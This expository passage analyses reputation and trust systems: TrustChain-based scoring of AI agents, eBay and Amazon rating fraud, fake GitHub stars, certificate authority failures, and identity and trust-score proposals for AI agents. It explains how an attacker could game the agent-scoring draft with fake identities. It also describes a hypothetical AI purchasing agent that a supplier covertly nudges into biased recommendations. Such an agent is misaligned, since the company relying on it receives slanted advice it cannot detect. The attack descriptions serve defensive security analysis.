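Iftode, who is also at Delft, has proposed using TrustChain records to score AI agents. The proposal is an internet draft, submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, with the intended status "experimental". The March version used only maximum flow. The version of 9 June 2026, which expires on 11 December 2026, added MeritRank's random walks as an alternative.

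An agent's score is the product of three numbers, each between 0 and 1. Connectivity measures how much trust reaches the agent from the trust roots, so an agent that receives none scores zero. Integrity is the fraction of the agent's chain that passes checks before the first error. Diversity is the number of partners the agent has dealt with, divided by five and capped at 1.

Iftode illustrates this with ten fakes that deal only with one another and score zero, which is an easy case because there are no attack edges. The harder case is a fake with a small link to a root, and here the draft is inconsistent. It calculates connectivity by dividing the flow from the roots by three, but in one place the flow is a fraction between 0 and 1, so no agent except a root could score above one third. Elsewhere it is the raw flow, and three units are enough for full marks.

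Under the second reading, an agent can easily get full marks. Every record adds half a unit to the edge from its signer to the other party, regardless of the size of the deal, how it went or who was the buyer. In the recommended set-up, software alongside each agent creates a record for every web request, and the software at the other end signs a matching one. Mallory could send six requests to a root, which would give the root's edge to Mallory a weight of three. Deals with four fakes would then bring Mallory's number of partners to five and Mallory's score to 1.0, the same as a root's.

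The fakes could score 1.0 too, by dealing with one another. The flow calculation limits only the trust each fake can get from colluding participants, although Iftode states that it limits the total for a group of fakes.

The random-walk option avoids this because fake identities placed side by side have to share the walks. But by default, each walk stops with probability 0.15 at each step, so a chain of fakes can collect up to 5.7 times what the attacker earned. At the stopping probability of 0.4 that Nasrulin and colleagues used in most of their tests, the limit is 1.5 times. The random-walk option also leaves out connectivity decay.

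The draft handles delegation more strictly. If an agent authorises others to act for it, its score is divided among them, so two delegates of an agent with a score of 1.0 get 0.5 each. Creating more delegates doesn't create more trust. If a delegate signs two conflicting records, the authorising agent's score also drops to zero, even if that agent has already withdrawn the authority.

Two programs implement the design and together pass more than 900 tests, but these check only that the software works correctly and that the two versions are compatible. Iftode also mentions an evaluation on the TAMAS benchmark but gives no results. The scoring formula has no time decay, so proof that an agent signed conflicting records keeps its score at zero indefinitely. Poor work does not lower the score, because the formula counts a botched job the same as a good one.

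## eBay, Amazon and the trade in ratings

Iftode's formula counts a botched job the same as a good one. Changing that would help only if customers reported botched jobs, and on the auction site eBay they rarely did. From 1996, eBay let members rate one another positive, neutral or negative. A member's score was the number of people who had rated them positive minus the number who had rated them negative. This score wasn't transitive, because everyone's opinion counted equally. But each rating was a trust edge, and a transitive score built from those ratings would reproduce their errors.

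Buyers on eBay had to pay the seller, usually a stranger, before they received anything. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 sellers for five months in 1999 and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once. In a separate sample of 36,233 sales, buyers left a rating about 52% of the time, a high rate given that rating takes effort and mostly benefits other people. Of these ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative.

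The few complaints that sellers received helped predict later ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser used sellers' records to estimate the chance that the next sale would bring a neutral or negative rating. The chance was 1.91% for a newcomer, 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and three negative ones. The two experienced sellers would have had similar scores, 100 and 97, but the second was about three times as likely to receive a neutral or negative rating.

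### What a good record was worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000. He assembled 200 pairs of closely matched lots, and a random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new identities. He gave buyers the same service under every name.

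The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name, though the margin of error runs from just below zero to nearly 20%. The difference is a real example of the dues that Friedman and Resnick expected newcomers to pay. As far as the researchers could tell, no buyer noticed that one dealer was running eight identities.

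The researchers then used invented buyers to give three of the new identities one or two negative ratings each. In 35 more pairs of sales, this made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006) found a bigger effect in the histories of eBay sellers. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 7% before the first negative rating and shrank by 7% afterwards. The rating may not have caused all of the change, since a seller whose service is getting worse could lose customers anyway.

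### Retaliation and mutual praise

Sellers could discourage complaints by threatening to complain back. eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could wait to see the buyer's rating and then give the same one in return. Many buyers also sold things on the site and had their own scores to protect.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) looked for retaliation in about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day, while those who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one took about three days. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Problems that annoy both sides, such as a lost parcel, wouldn't explain why the correlation depended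 so much on who rated second.

Buyers and sellers also tended to return each other's praise. If they had decided independently whether to leave a rating, both would have done so in about 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one. This helped get successful sales on record, but it may also have kept unhappy buyers quiet. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's data, only 0.07% of buyers left a neutral or negative rating when a satisfied seller rated first, compared with 0.81% when a satisfied seller waited. Sellers who rated early may simply have been better sellers. Still, Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of eBay sales, far more than their ratings showed.

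### Hiding or separating the ratings

Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared two remedies. One was a blind system, in which neither side's rating appears until both are in or a deadline passes. The other kept the existing ratings but let buyers add separate ones that sellers couldn't answer. The main risk of a blind system was that people would leave fewer ratings once they could no longer trade them. Separate ratings left that trade in place, but an unhappy buyer could praise the seller in the old rating to avoid retaliation and be honest only in the new one. The two sets might then diverge, making records harder for newcomers to interpret.

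Two other sites provide some evidence about the effects of blind ratings. RentACoder, where customers hired programmers, switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between customers' and programmers' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings, and the average rating hardly changed. MercadoLivre, eBay's site in Brazil, also used blind ratings. On that site, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Differences in payment or postal services could explain some of that gap.

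The researchers also set up an experimental market with 192 students. Sellers chose the quality of the goods after each auction. Buyers paid automatically, so they couldn't misbehave, and any bad rating from a seller had to be retaliation. Under eBay's existing rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Separate ratings by buyers increased the gains by 27%. Blind ratings increased them by 16%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

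eBay introduced separate ratings in 2007. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages, and only for sellers with at least ten such ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had marked them down. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving anything but positive ratings for buyers. Its announcement said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

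In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used eBay's star ratings to check whether sellers behaved better after the 2008 change. The stars were already anonymous, so the change gave buyers no obvious reason to award them differently. Across about 5,200 sellers, the average rose by 0.058 from 4.71, which is small on a five-point scale but nearly a third of the standard deviation between sellers. Sellers with averages below 4.75 improved by 0.09 and the rest by 0.03. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate after the change, so Klein and colleagues conclude that the bad ones mostly stayed and made more effort.

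A year after the change, the older ratings of members in the study were still 99.5% positive on average, partly because buyers could now receive only positive ones. A rule such as "deal with anyone above 95%" would have excluded very few of these members.

### Ratings for a penny

These reforms helped honest buyers speak up, but they did little about the sale of ratings. Since 2000, eBay had accepted ratings only from the buyer and seller in a transaction. Members got around this by arranging sales solely to produce ratings.

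Jennifer Brown and John Morgan documented this trade in 2006. According to *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), an account from their university, 526 sellers posted 6,526 such listings between June and December 2005, and 5,127 of them sold. Most of the listings had a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged 30 cents in fees, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale, but both the buyer and the seller could receive a positive rating. One popular item was an electronic booklet on how to get positive ratings by buying 100 things that cost almost nothing.

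One seller made 304 of these offers in June 2005, at a total loss of $87.64. Once his score reached 598, he started auctioning plots of undeveloped land, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. All his ratings until then had been positive, but none of his land sales earned a positive rating. eBay's score treated the sale of a one-cent booklet the same as the sale of land.

### Refunds for five stars

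On Amazon, the most important ratings are customers' reviews of products. Sellers can't retaliate against reviewers in the same way, but they can pay for positive reviews. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) points out that small sellers with little brand recognition have the strongest incentive to do so.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups with around 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. The researchers then tracked those products on Amazon, along with similar products that came up in the same searches.

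The seller asked a reviewer to find the product by searching for certain keywords, buy it at full price, and usually wait ten days before posting a five-star review. The seller then refunded the money through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase". Sellers wanted reviewers with American accounts and a history of past reviews. The reviewers were mostly real people with real accounts, so the scheme relied on collusion rather than Sybil identities.

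Most of the 1,500 products weren't new, so they didn't fit the case in which economists had suggested fake reviews might be fairly harmless. In that case, the seller of a good new product buys a few reviews to get started and then earns honest ones, much as a company might pay for advertising. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon, and the average rating when recruitment began was already 4.4 stars, slightly higher than that of competing products.

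After recruitment began, the number of new reviews each week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. Sales and search position also improved. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. When sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. The increase was largest for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Buyers seem to have found the products worse than the reviews had led them to expect.

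Sellers also cut prices and bought advertisements during these campaigns, so the reviews might not have caused the extra sales. To test this, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period did not get the usual boost to their ratings. The researchers compared them with other products whose sellers bought reviews and found that the reviews increased sales.

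### When a false rating pays

A seller who cares only about money will buy a false rating if

q × m > c + p × L.

Here q is the number of extra genuine sales the rating brings, m is the profit on each, c is the cost of the rating, p is the chance of being caught, and L is what the seller loses if caught.

He and colleagues worked out the cost of a fake review, c, and the profit on a genuine sale, m, for a $25 product, leaving out the risk of punishment. Suppose the product costs $15 to make and Amazon takes 8% of each sale. The seller refunds the reviewer's $25 plus sales tax and PayPal's fee, gets $23 back from Amazon, and gives away a product that cost $15 to make. The review therefore costs about $19.40. A genuine sale earns $8 in profit, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40, a genuine sale earns only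 $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

When two products sell for the same price, false reviews are a better investment for the one that is cheaper to make, which is often the worse one. He et al. think that many cheap imports have such high margins that roughly one extra sale covers the cost of a false review.

On eBay, c was 29 cents. Postcard buyers paid 8.1% more to a seller with a good record. If land buyers had done the same, the land seller would have gained $178 on a single $2,200 plot, twice what his penny sales cost him. At $15 a sale, the same premium would be worth about $1.20, and he would have needed more than 70 sales to break even. The cost of a false rating doesn't depend on the size of the deal it later helps to win, so cheap ratings are most dangerous where a single score covers both small and large deals. For AI agents, c can be even lower, because a rating in the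 public registry ERC-8004 doesn't require buying and refunding a product.

### Bought stars on GitHub

Giving a star on GitHub is free, but developers often take stars as a sign that a project's software is worth using. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched several years of public activity for accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspicious stars and a rapid increase in 2024.

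Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware. Many of the others went to AI or cryptocurrency projects. Bought stars helped a project attract genuine ones for less than two months, then became a liability. This brief boost resembles what happened on Amazon, and it would be enough for someone distributing malware, who only needs people to install the program once.

Fake stars can also corrupt scores based on them. The index of Vouch files described earlier gives a vouch more weight if it comes from a project with many stars. An attacker could therefore buy stars for a project and use it to vouch for the attacker's other accounts, and the index would treat each vouch as coming from a popular project.

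### Detection and deletion

Amazon does catch many false reviews. It eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews for the products for which He and colleagues saw reviewers being recruited, compared with 23% for similar products. The deleted reviews tended to be longer and have more photos than those it kept, so Amazon wasn't just removing crude fakes.

But Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, and half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days. The typical recruitment campaign the researchers observed lasted six days, so the seller had already made the extra sales by the time the reviews disappeared. The researchers didn't see Amazon ban sellers for this or lower their products in its search results, so for many sellers L was probably small. The researchers suggest that pushing a product down the search results when its fake reviews are deleted could make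 the practice unprofitable.

A more promising way to find fake reviews is to look at who writes them. Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews* explains that sellers who buy reviews have to get them from a relatively small number of people, so their products share far more reviewers than unrelated products normally would. Researchers could identify these products with high accuracy from this pattern. The search for fake GitHub stars relied on a similar idea. A seller could hide better by using reviewers who also review many honest sellers' products, or by paying for new accounts, but either would increase c.

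Fake reviews are becoming harder to detect from their text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from ones written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better.

AI doesn't necessarily make fake reviews much cheaper on Amazon. Most of the $19.40 in the example goes on the product, fees and tax, and an AI-written review still needs a purchase to get the "verified purchase" label. AI probably makes a bigger difference on sites where anyone can post a review without buying anything, because writing the review was most of the cost there.

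### Lawsuits and the American rule

Legal action can raise L. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had paid for fake reviews on Amazon. In 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that brokered fake reviews. Sherry He and colleagues had seen Facebook delete such groups and new ones soon appear, so closing groups without penalising their administrators had achieved little.

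A US federal rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews generated by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, which covers the refunds in the Facebook groups. The rule prohibits buying fake followers or views to misrepresent one's influence for commercial purposes. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the rule.

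At that level, even a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty adds $50 to the expected cost of a $19.40 review. In December 2025 the Commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations, but a seller's estimate of p probably depends more on how often the Commission collects penalties, particularly from sellers abroad. In the Amazon study, most of the sellers whose location the researchers could identify were in China.

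### Which remedies need an operator

Some of these remedies would work in a network that nobody runs. Software can ignore sellers' ratings of buyers. To keep ratings blind, each side can publish a hash of its rating first and reveal the rating later. Neither side can then change its rating after seeing the other's, although a side that dislikes the other's rating can still refuse to reveal its own. Two signatures or a payment record can show that a rating belongs to a recorded deal, but the penny sales were recorded deals too.

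Detection doesn't need an operator either, if the ratings are public. The researchers who studied Amazon and GitHub used data that anyone could collect. But an operator can see more, such as payment details and the devices people log in from.

eBay's anonymous averages are harder to reproduce, because someone has to hold the individual ratings and keep them secret. Deletion also needs an operator if it is to apply to everyone. Without one, each participant has to decide which ratings to ignore, and those who don't keep up will go on trusting the fakes. The PGP keyservers had this problem with junk signatures, which nobody had the authority to remove.

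Bans and fines depend most heavily on a central authority. Someone has to link an account to a person or company. Otherwise, a banned seller can return under a new name, and a court cannot tell whom to fine. eBay began asking new members who registered with certain free email addresses for a credit card, so that it could notice if the same card appeared again. Resnick and Zeckhauser thought this made it harder, but not impossible, to return under a new identity.

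## Certificate authorities and their failures

On the web, certificate authorities link names to keys. When Alice opens her bank's website, the site sends her browser a public key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to that web address. The browser has a built-in list of root authorities, and it accepts the certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. These authorities are trust roots, like the ones in EigenTrust, but companies such as Apple and Google choose them, and most users have never heard of them.

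To get an ordinary certificate, a site's owner has to show that they control its address. For example, the authority may give the owner a code to publish in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. The authority doesn't check whether the owner is honest, so a swindler who registers an address that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

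### Full trust at every step

A root authority signs certificates for intermediates, which then sign for websites or for further intermediates. Because the root rarely signs websites' certificates directly, its key can stay locked away. Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that authorities create root keys in a formal ceremony, inside hardware that erases them if a thief tries to break it open.

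They take this much care because anyone who can use a root key can make a valid certificate for any address in the world. An intermediate usually has the same power, since most are not restricted to certain addresses, although a root authority can restrict them. Trust doesn't decay with each hop either, so Alice's browser trusts a site at the end of a long chain as much as one at the end of a short chain. A root authority's signature on the web can also make an intermediate a trusted signer without asking Alice, whereas in PGP the owner of a valid key doesn't become a trusted signer until she says so.

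A browser accepts a certificate that has a valid chain to any authority it trusts. Suppose it trusts 50 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is about 40%. A bank can't protect itself by picking a careful authority, because the browser would also accept a false certificate from any of the others.

Authorities can also lose track of who has received their trust. According to a 2026 incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, the Japanese authority SECOM signed a certificate for another authority's key. This extended Chrome's trust to intermediate authorities that outside organisations already ran beneath that key. SECOM knew it needed Chrome's approval to create such intermediates directly under a trusted root, but it hadn't applied the same reasoning to this indirect route.

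### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and government services. In 2011 an intruder used it to spy on people in Iran. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), in which the security company Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in from copies of 265 computer systems.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and then into its office network. The eight servers that issued certificates were on a separate part of the network with no direct connection to the internet. The intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines, and on 10 July succeeded in issuing a false certificate. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates, including one that covered all addresses ending in google.com. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* lists antivirus software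 and adequate passwords among the basic protections that DigiNotar lacked.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware, but the intruder could use a key without stealing it, as long as the key was active. Activating a key required a smartcard, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had used the cards. Some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, so their keys were active at those times, which the intruder may have exploited.

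On 19 July a routine check, delayed because it had been out of order, found certificates that didn't match DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By 28 July it knew that someone in Iran had checked whether one of them was valid. It believed it had contained the break-in and didn't tell the public, but it had missed the Google certificate. The intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs.

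In August, someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic on a large scale. The attacker probably planted false entries in DNS servers, so that people who typed Google's address reached the attacker's machine instead. Their browsers received a valid certificate and showed no warning. Many browsers checked DigiNotar's server to see whether the company had revoked the certificate, and it hadn't. Those queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share one address and some older browsers didn't send such queries.

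The attack came to light on 28 August, when a user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail. Chrome had an extra check for Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

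DigiNotar's honest customers also lost their certificates, because the intruder could have made certificates that looked identical to real ones, so nobody could rely on any the company had issued. DigiNotar revoked most of the remaining certificates in November, but it exempted those used by the Dutch tax administration.

The intruder had left the same signature in March at Comodo, a much larger authority. Comodo quickly revoked the false certificates and told the browser makers, who kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities.

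### Misuse, concealment and size

Sometimes a certificate authority gives signing power to a party that misuses it. CNNIC, which manages China's internet addresses, gave an intermediate certificate to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. MCS had agreed to sign certificates only for addresses it had registered, but the intermediate certificate didn't enforce that limit. MCS put the key in a device that intercepted web traffic on its network, and the device created certificates for whatever sites people visited, including Google's. Google discovered this in March 2015, and Chrome and Firefox soon stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC.

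The Chinese authority WoSign bought an Israeli one, StartCom, in 2015 without disclosing the purchase. When Mozilla investigated the next year, it also found that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Mozilla and Google stopped trusting new certificates from both companies. The concealed purchase resembles a Sybil attack, since two authorities that appeared independent had one owner. If Mozilla had removed only WoSign, the owner could have kept issuing trusted certificates through StartCom.

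Symantec was a harder case because of its size. By Google's figures, it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015. That September, Google found that Symantec staff had made test certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec first counted 23 test certificates for other people's domains, but wider audits found more than 2,600 for domains that were unregistered or belonged to others. In 2017 a researcher found further problems at a partner company that Symantec had allowed to check applicants. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, which Symantec disputed.

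Dropping Symantec at once would have broken a large part of the web, so Chrome rejected its older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, three years after the first discovery. By then Symantec had sold the business. Browsers removed DigiNotar within a week of the first public report. The threat of removal is therefore weakest against the authorities that could do the most damage.

Browser makers have since become more willing to act even when there has been no attack. Entrust, another large authority, repeatedly broke the rules and failed to make promised improvements. In 2024 it was slow to revoke about 26,000 certificates that had a minor formatting error. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, published that June, Dickson (2024) called Chrome's decision to stop trusting new Entrust certificates "firm", though he left open a way for the company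 to regain trust. Let's Encrypt, which provides free certificates, responded differently to its own technical mistake. It reported in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) that it had issued two certificates without a required field and had halted issuance until it fixed its settings.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* says that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary failed that test in 2025, and *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* gives 31 July as the cut-off for their new certificates. Chrome also set a cut-off for the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional because some of its intermediates didn't meet a new policy. Firmaprofesional then decided in 2026 to leave, according to its report on Mozilla Bugzilla.

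Cut-offs like these let existing certificates work until they expire, which gives customers time to switch. But an authority could get around the cut-off by backdating new certificates, as WoSign did. Chrome can now get a more reliable date from the public logs of a system called Certificate Transparency.

### Public logs of certificates

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar attack. It works as follows:

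1. The authority sends a certificate to several public logs before giving it to the site's owner.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate soon, usually within 24 hours.
3. The site shows the timestamps to the browser along with the certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject certificates that don't have them.
4. Monitors, which can be site owners or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates that the owner didn't request.

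A log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log computes a hash of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash covers everything. The operator signs this top hash, which would change if any old certificate were changed. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs only about 30 hashes, because the number of hashes halves at each level. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. As with TrustChain, an operator that shows different logs to different people can be caught if they compare what it signed.

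Certificate Transparency logs make false certificates visible but don't stop anyone from issuing them. They also help only if someone checks them. Google watches for certificates issued in its own name, but a small shop probably doesn't.

An attack in October 2026 shows the value and limits of the logs. Attackers hijacked the registries that manage web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Because they controlled the DNS entries, they could pass the certificate authorities' ordinary test for ownership. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports 12 unauthorised certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs found 32 in all.

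Chrome blocked the certificates and used the logs to find other victims. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) advises site owners to monitor the logs and to publish a DNS record listing the authorities that may issue certificates for them. That record would stop an honest authority from issuing a certificate by mistake, but someone who controls the registry may also be able to change it.

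### Keys that anyone could guess

Later that month, a researcher named Wayne reported that eight intermediate certificates belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra had guessable private keys. A key of this type should be a random 384-bit number, which allows about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. In these keys, all but the last eight bits were zero, so an attacker needed at most 255 guesses. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys, one of which was the number 4, on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates had been public since April 2025 and had passed every routine check.

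Firefox and Chrome blocked eMudhra's compromised intermediate certificates directly. Removing eMudhra's root wouldn't have been enough, because a root belonging to Sectigo, formerly Comodo, had also signed them. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 on a Saturday and finished blocking the intermediates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

The logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates. Browsers that require log timestamps would have rejected any forgery that the attacker had not publicly logged. But Helme points out that most other programs check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Software written in Python, Node.js or Go normally relies on a stored list of authorities until somebody updates it. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*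 (2026) warned that anyone could impersonate any website to a program that still trusted the intermediates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows whether attackers did so.

AI agents often reach web services through software of this kind, so a shopping agent might have accepted a fake shop that its owner's browser would have blocked.

eMudhra announced that it would leave the global business of certifying websites. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* judged its answers about how it handled keys unconvincing, and set a cut-off of 16 November for its remaining root. The record of the incident, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that two Indian government sites no longer loaded.

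### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but this protects only people whose software detects the revocation. Browsers used to download lists of revoked certificates or, as browsers in Iran did, query the authority about each one. These queries slowed pages down and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. The authority's server often failed to respond, and most browsers then accepted the certificate. An attacker who could intercept Alice's connection to her bank could usually block the response too.

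Browser makers now send out their own lists of revoked certificates. Mozilla (2026) is working on separating revocations made for security reasons, such as a stolen key, from routine ones, so that Firefox can enforce the important ones more reliably.

Authorities are often slow to revoke certificates, partly because revocation disrupts honest customers. The rules require them to act within 24 hours in some cases, but the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, concedes in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that this doesn't consistently happen. In October 2026 an error in GoDaddy's documentation led to the loss of 403,643 certificates, as Antipov (2026) reported in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, and browsers showed warnings on government sites that nobody had attacked.

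An expiry date is more dependable, because a program can check it without contacting anyone. It is a form of time decay with a sudden cut-off. The maximum lifetime of a website's certificate has fallen steadily:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
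| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

*Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Apple imposed the 398-day limit after authorities refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily. The latest cuts met little resistance. In April 2025, 25 authorities voted for them and five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted were in favour. eMudhra voted for the cuts in the same month that it created its guessable keys.

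According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts on the day the authority issued it and becomes less reliable with age. For example, the owner might sell the address and keep a working certificate for it. Authorities will therefore also have to check who controls an address more often, and by 2029 they won't be able to reuse a check for more than 10 days. If a key leaks at a random point in a certificate's life, an attacker can use it for an average of 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

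A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have helped only a little in the DigiNotar case. The false Google certificate was issued on 10 July, so it would have expired on 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked it. Most of the spying would already have happened. Shorter lifetimes for websites' certificates help even less against a compromised intermediate, because whoever has its key can keep issuing new ones.

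### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS), an open specification still in draft, would extend this system to AI agents. The Linux Foundation hosts the project. Each agent's name combines a web address, such as payments.example.com, with a version number. A registration authority records the agent, and a public log provides a receipt. Other agents can then check that the name belongs to that address, that the registration is current and that the agent they are talking to holds the right key.

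This would be useful against impostors. If a travel agent program knows an airline's web address, it could tell the airline's booking agent from a copy run by a thief. It would be less effective against Sybil identities. An attacker could put a thousand agents under one address, where others could see the connection, or pay perhaps $10 a year for each separate address. The registry hijacks show that an identity based on a web address is only as secure as the registry behind it.

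Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a company that uses an AI agent to choose suppliers. One supplier buys the agent and nudges it to recommend that supplier's products. The agent's software and web address stay the same, so the company notices nothing. With ANS, he says, the company could check who operates the agent and whether its owner or software has changed.

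That would help if the register recorded the sale. But a supplier could get the same result by paying the existing owner, which would leave no change of ownership to record. Checking the software has limits too, because an agent's behaviour can change with its instructions or with a model that runs on someone else's computers. And an unchanged agent might have been biased from the start.

Sine is the chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS and sells web addresses and certificates. A standard that gave every agent an address would probably help GoDaddy's business. The project makes a narrower claim than he does. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states, "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

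### An authority that signs a trust score

Under the *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026), an authority also judges conduct. The specification is an early draft for AGTP, a proposed protocol for AI agents. Hood works for a company called Nomotic.

The draft sorts agents into three tiers by how well they have proved their identity. An agent can reach the top tier if its operator proves control of a web address, or if a "governance platform" enters the agent's registration in a public log. Another route combines a web address with a blockchain account. The draft treats these routes as equally strong, but a log entry alone shows only that someone registered the agent. The draft also requires a certificate from an authority, so the strength of the log route depends on what that authority checked.

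Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1, which an issuer calculates and signs. Before relying on a score, a buyer checks the signature, the age of the score and whether the issuer is one it accepts. An issuer gives every buyer the same score for a given agent. The issuer is the trust root, so the buyer has to trust its judgment but doesn't need to follow a chain of other agents' opinions.

Hood insists that tier and score are different. A well-identified agent can have a score of 0.30 because it behaved badly, while a poorly identified one can have 0.85. But the score can include "provenance", which covers how the agent proved its identity. In the draft's example, an agent with 0.95 for provenance and 0.70 for past behaviour has an overall score of 0.78. A buyer who looks only at the total could think the agent has behaved better than it has.

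The draft also suggests giving new agents a starting score between 0.40 and 0.60, so any agent below that range has the usual incentive to whitewash, or return under a new identity. It would have to register again, perhaps with a new web address, but that might cost less than a single fraud would earn.

Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, yet allows issuers up to five minutes between updates. A score updated every five minutes would meet that recommendation only a tenth of the time. The timestamp also shows only when the issuer calculated the score, so a score from ten seconds ago could be based on evidence from last year.

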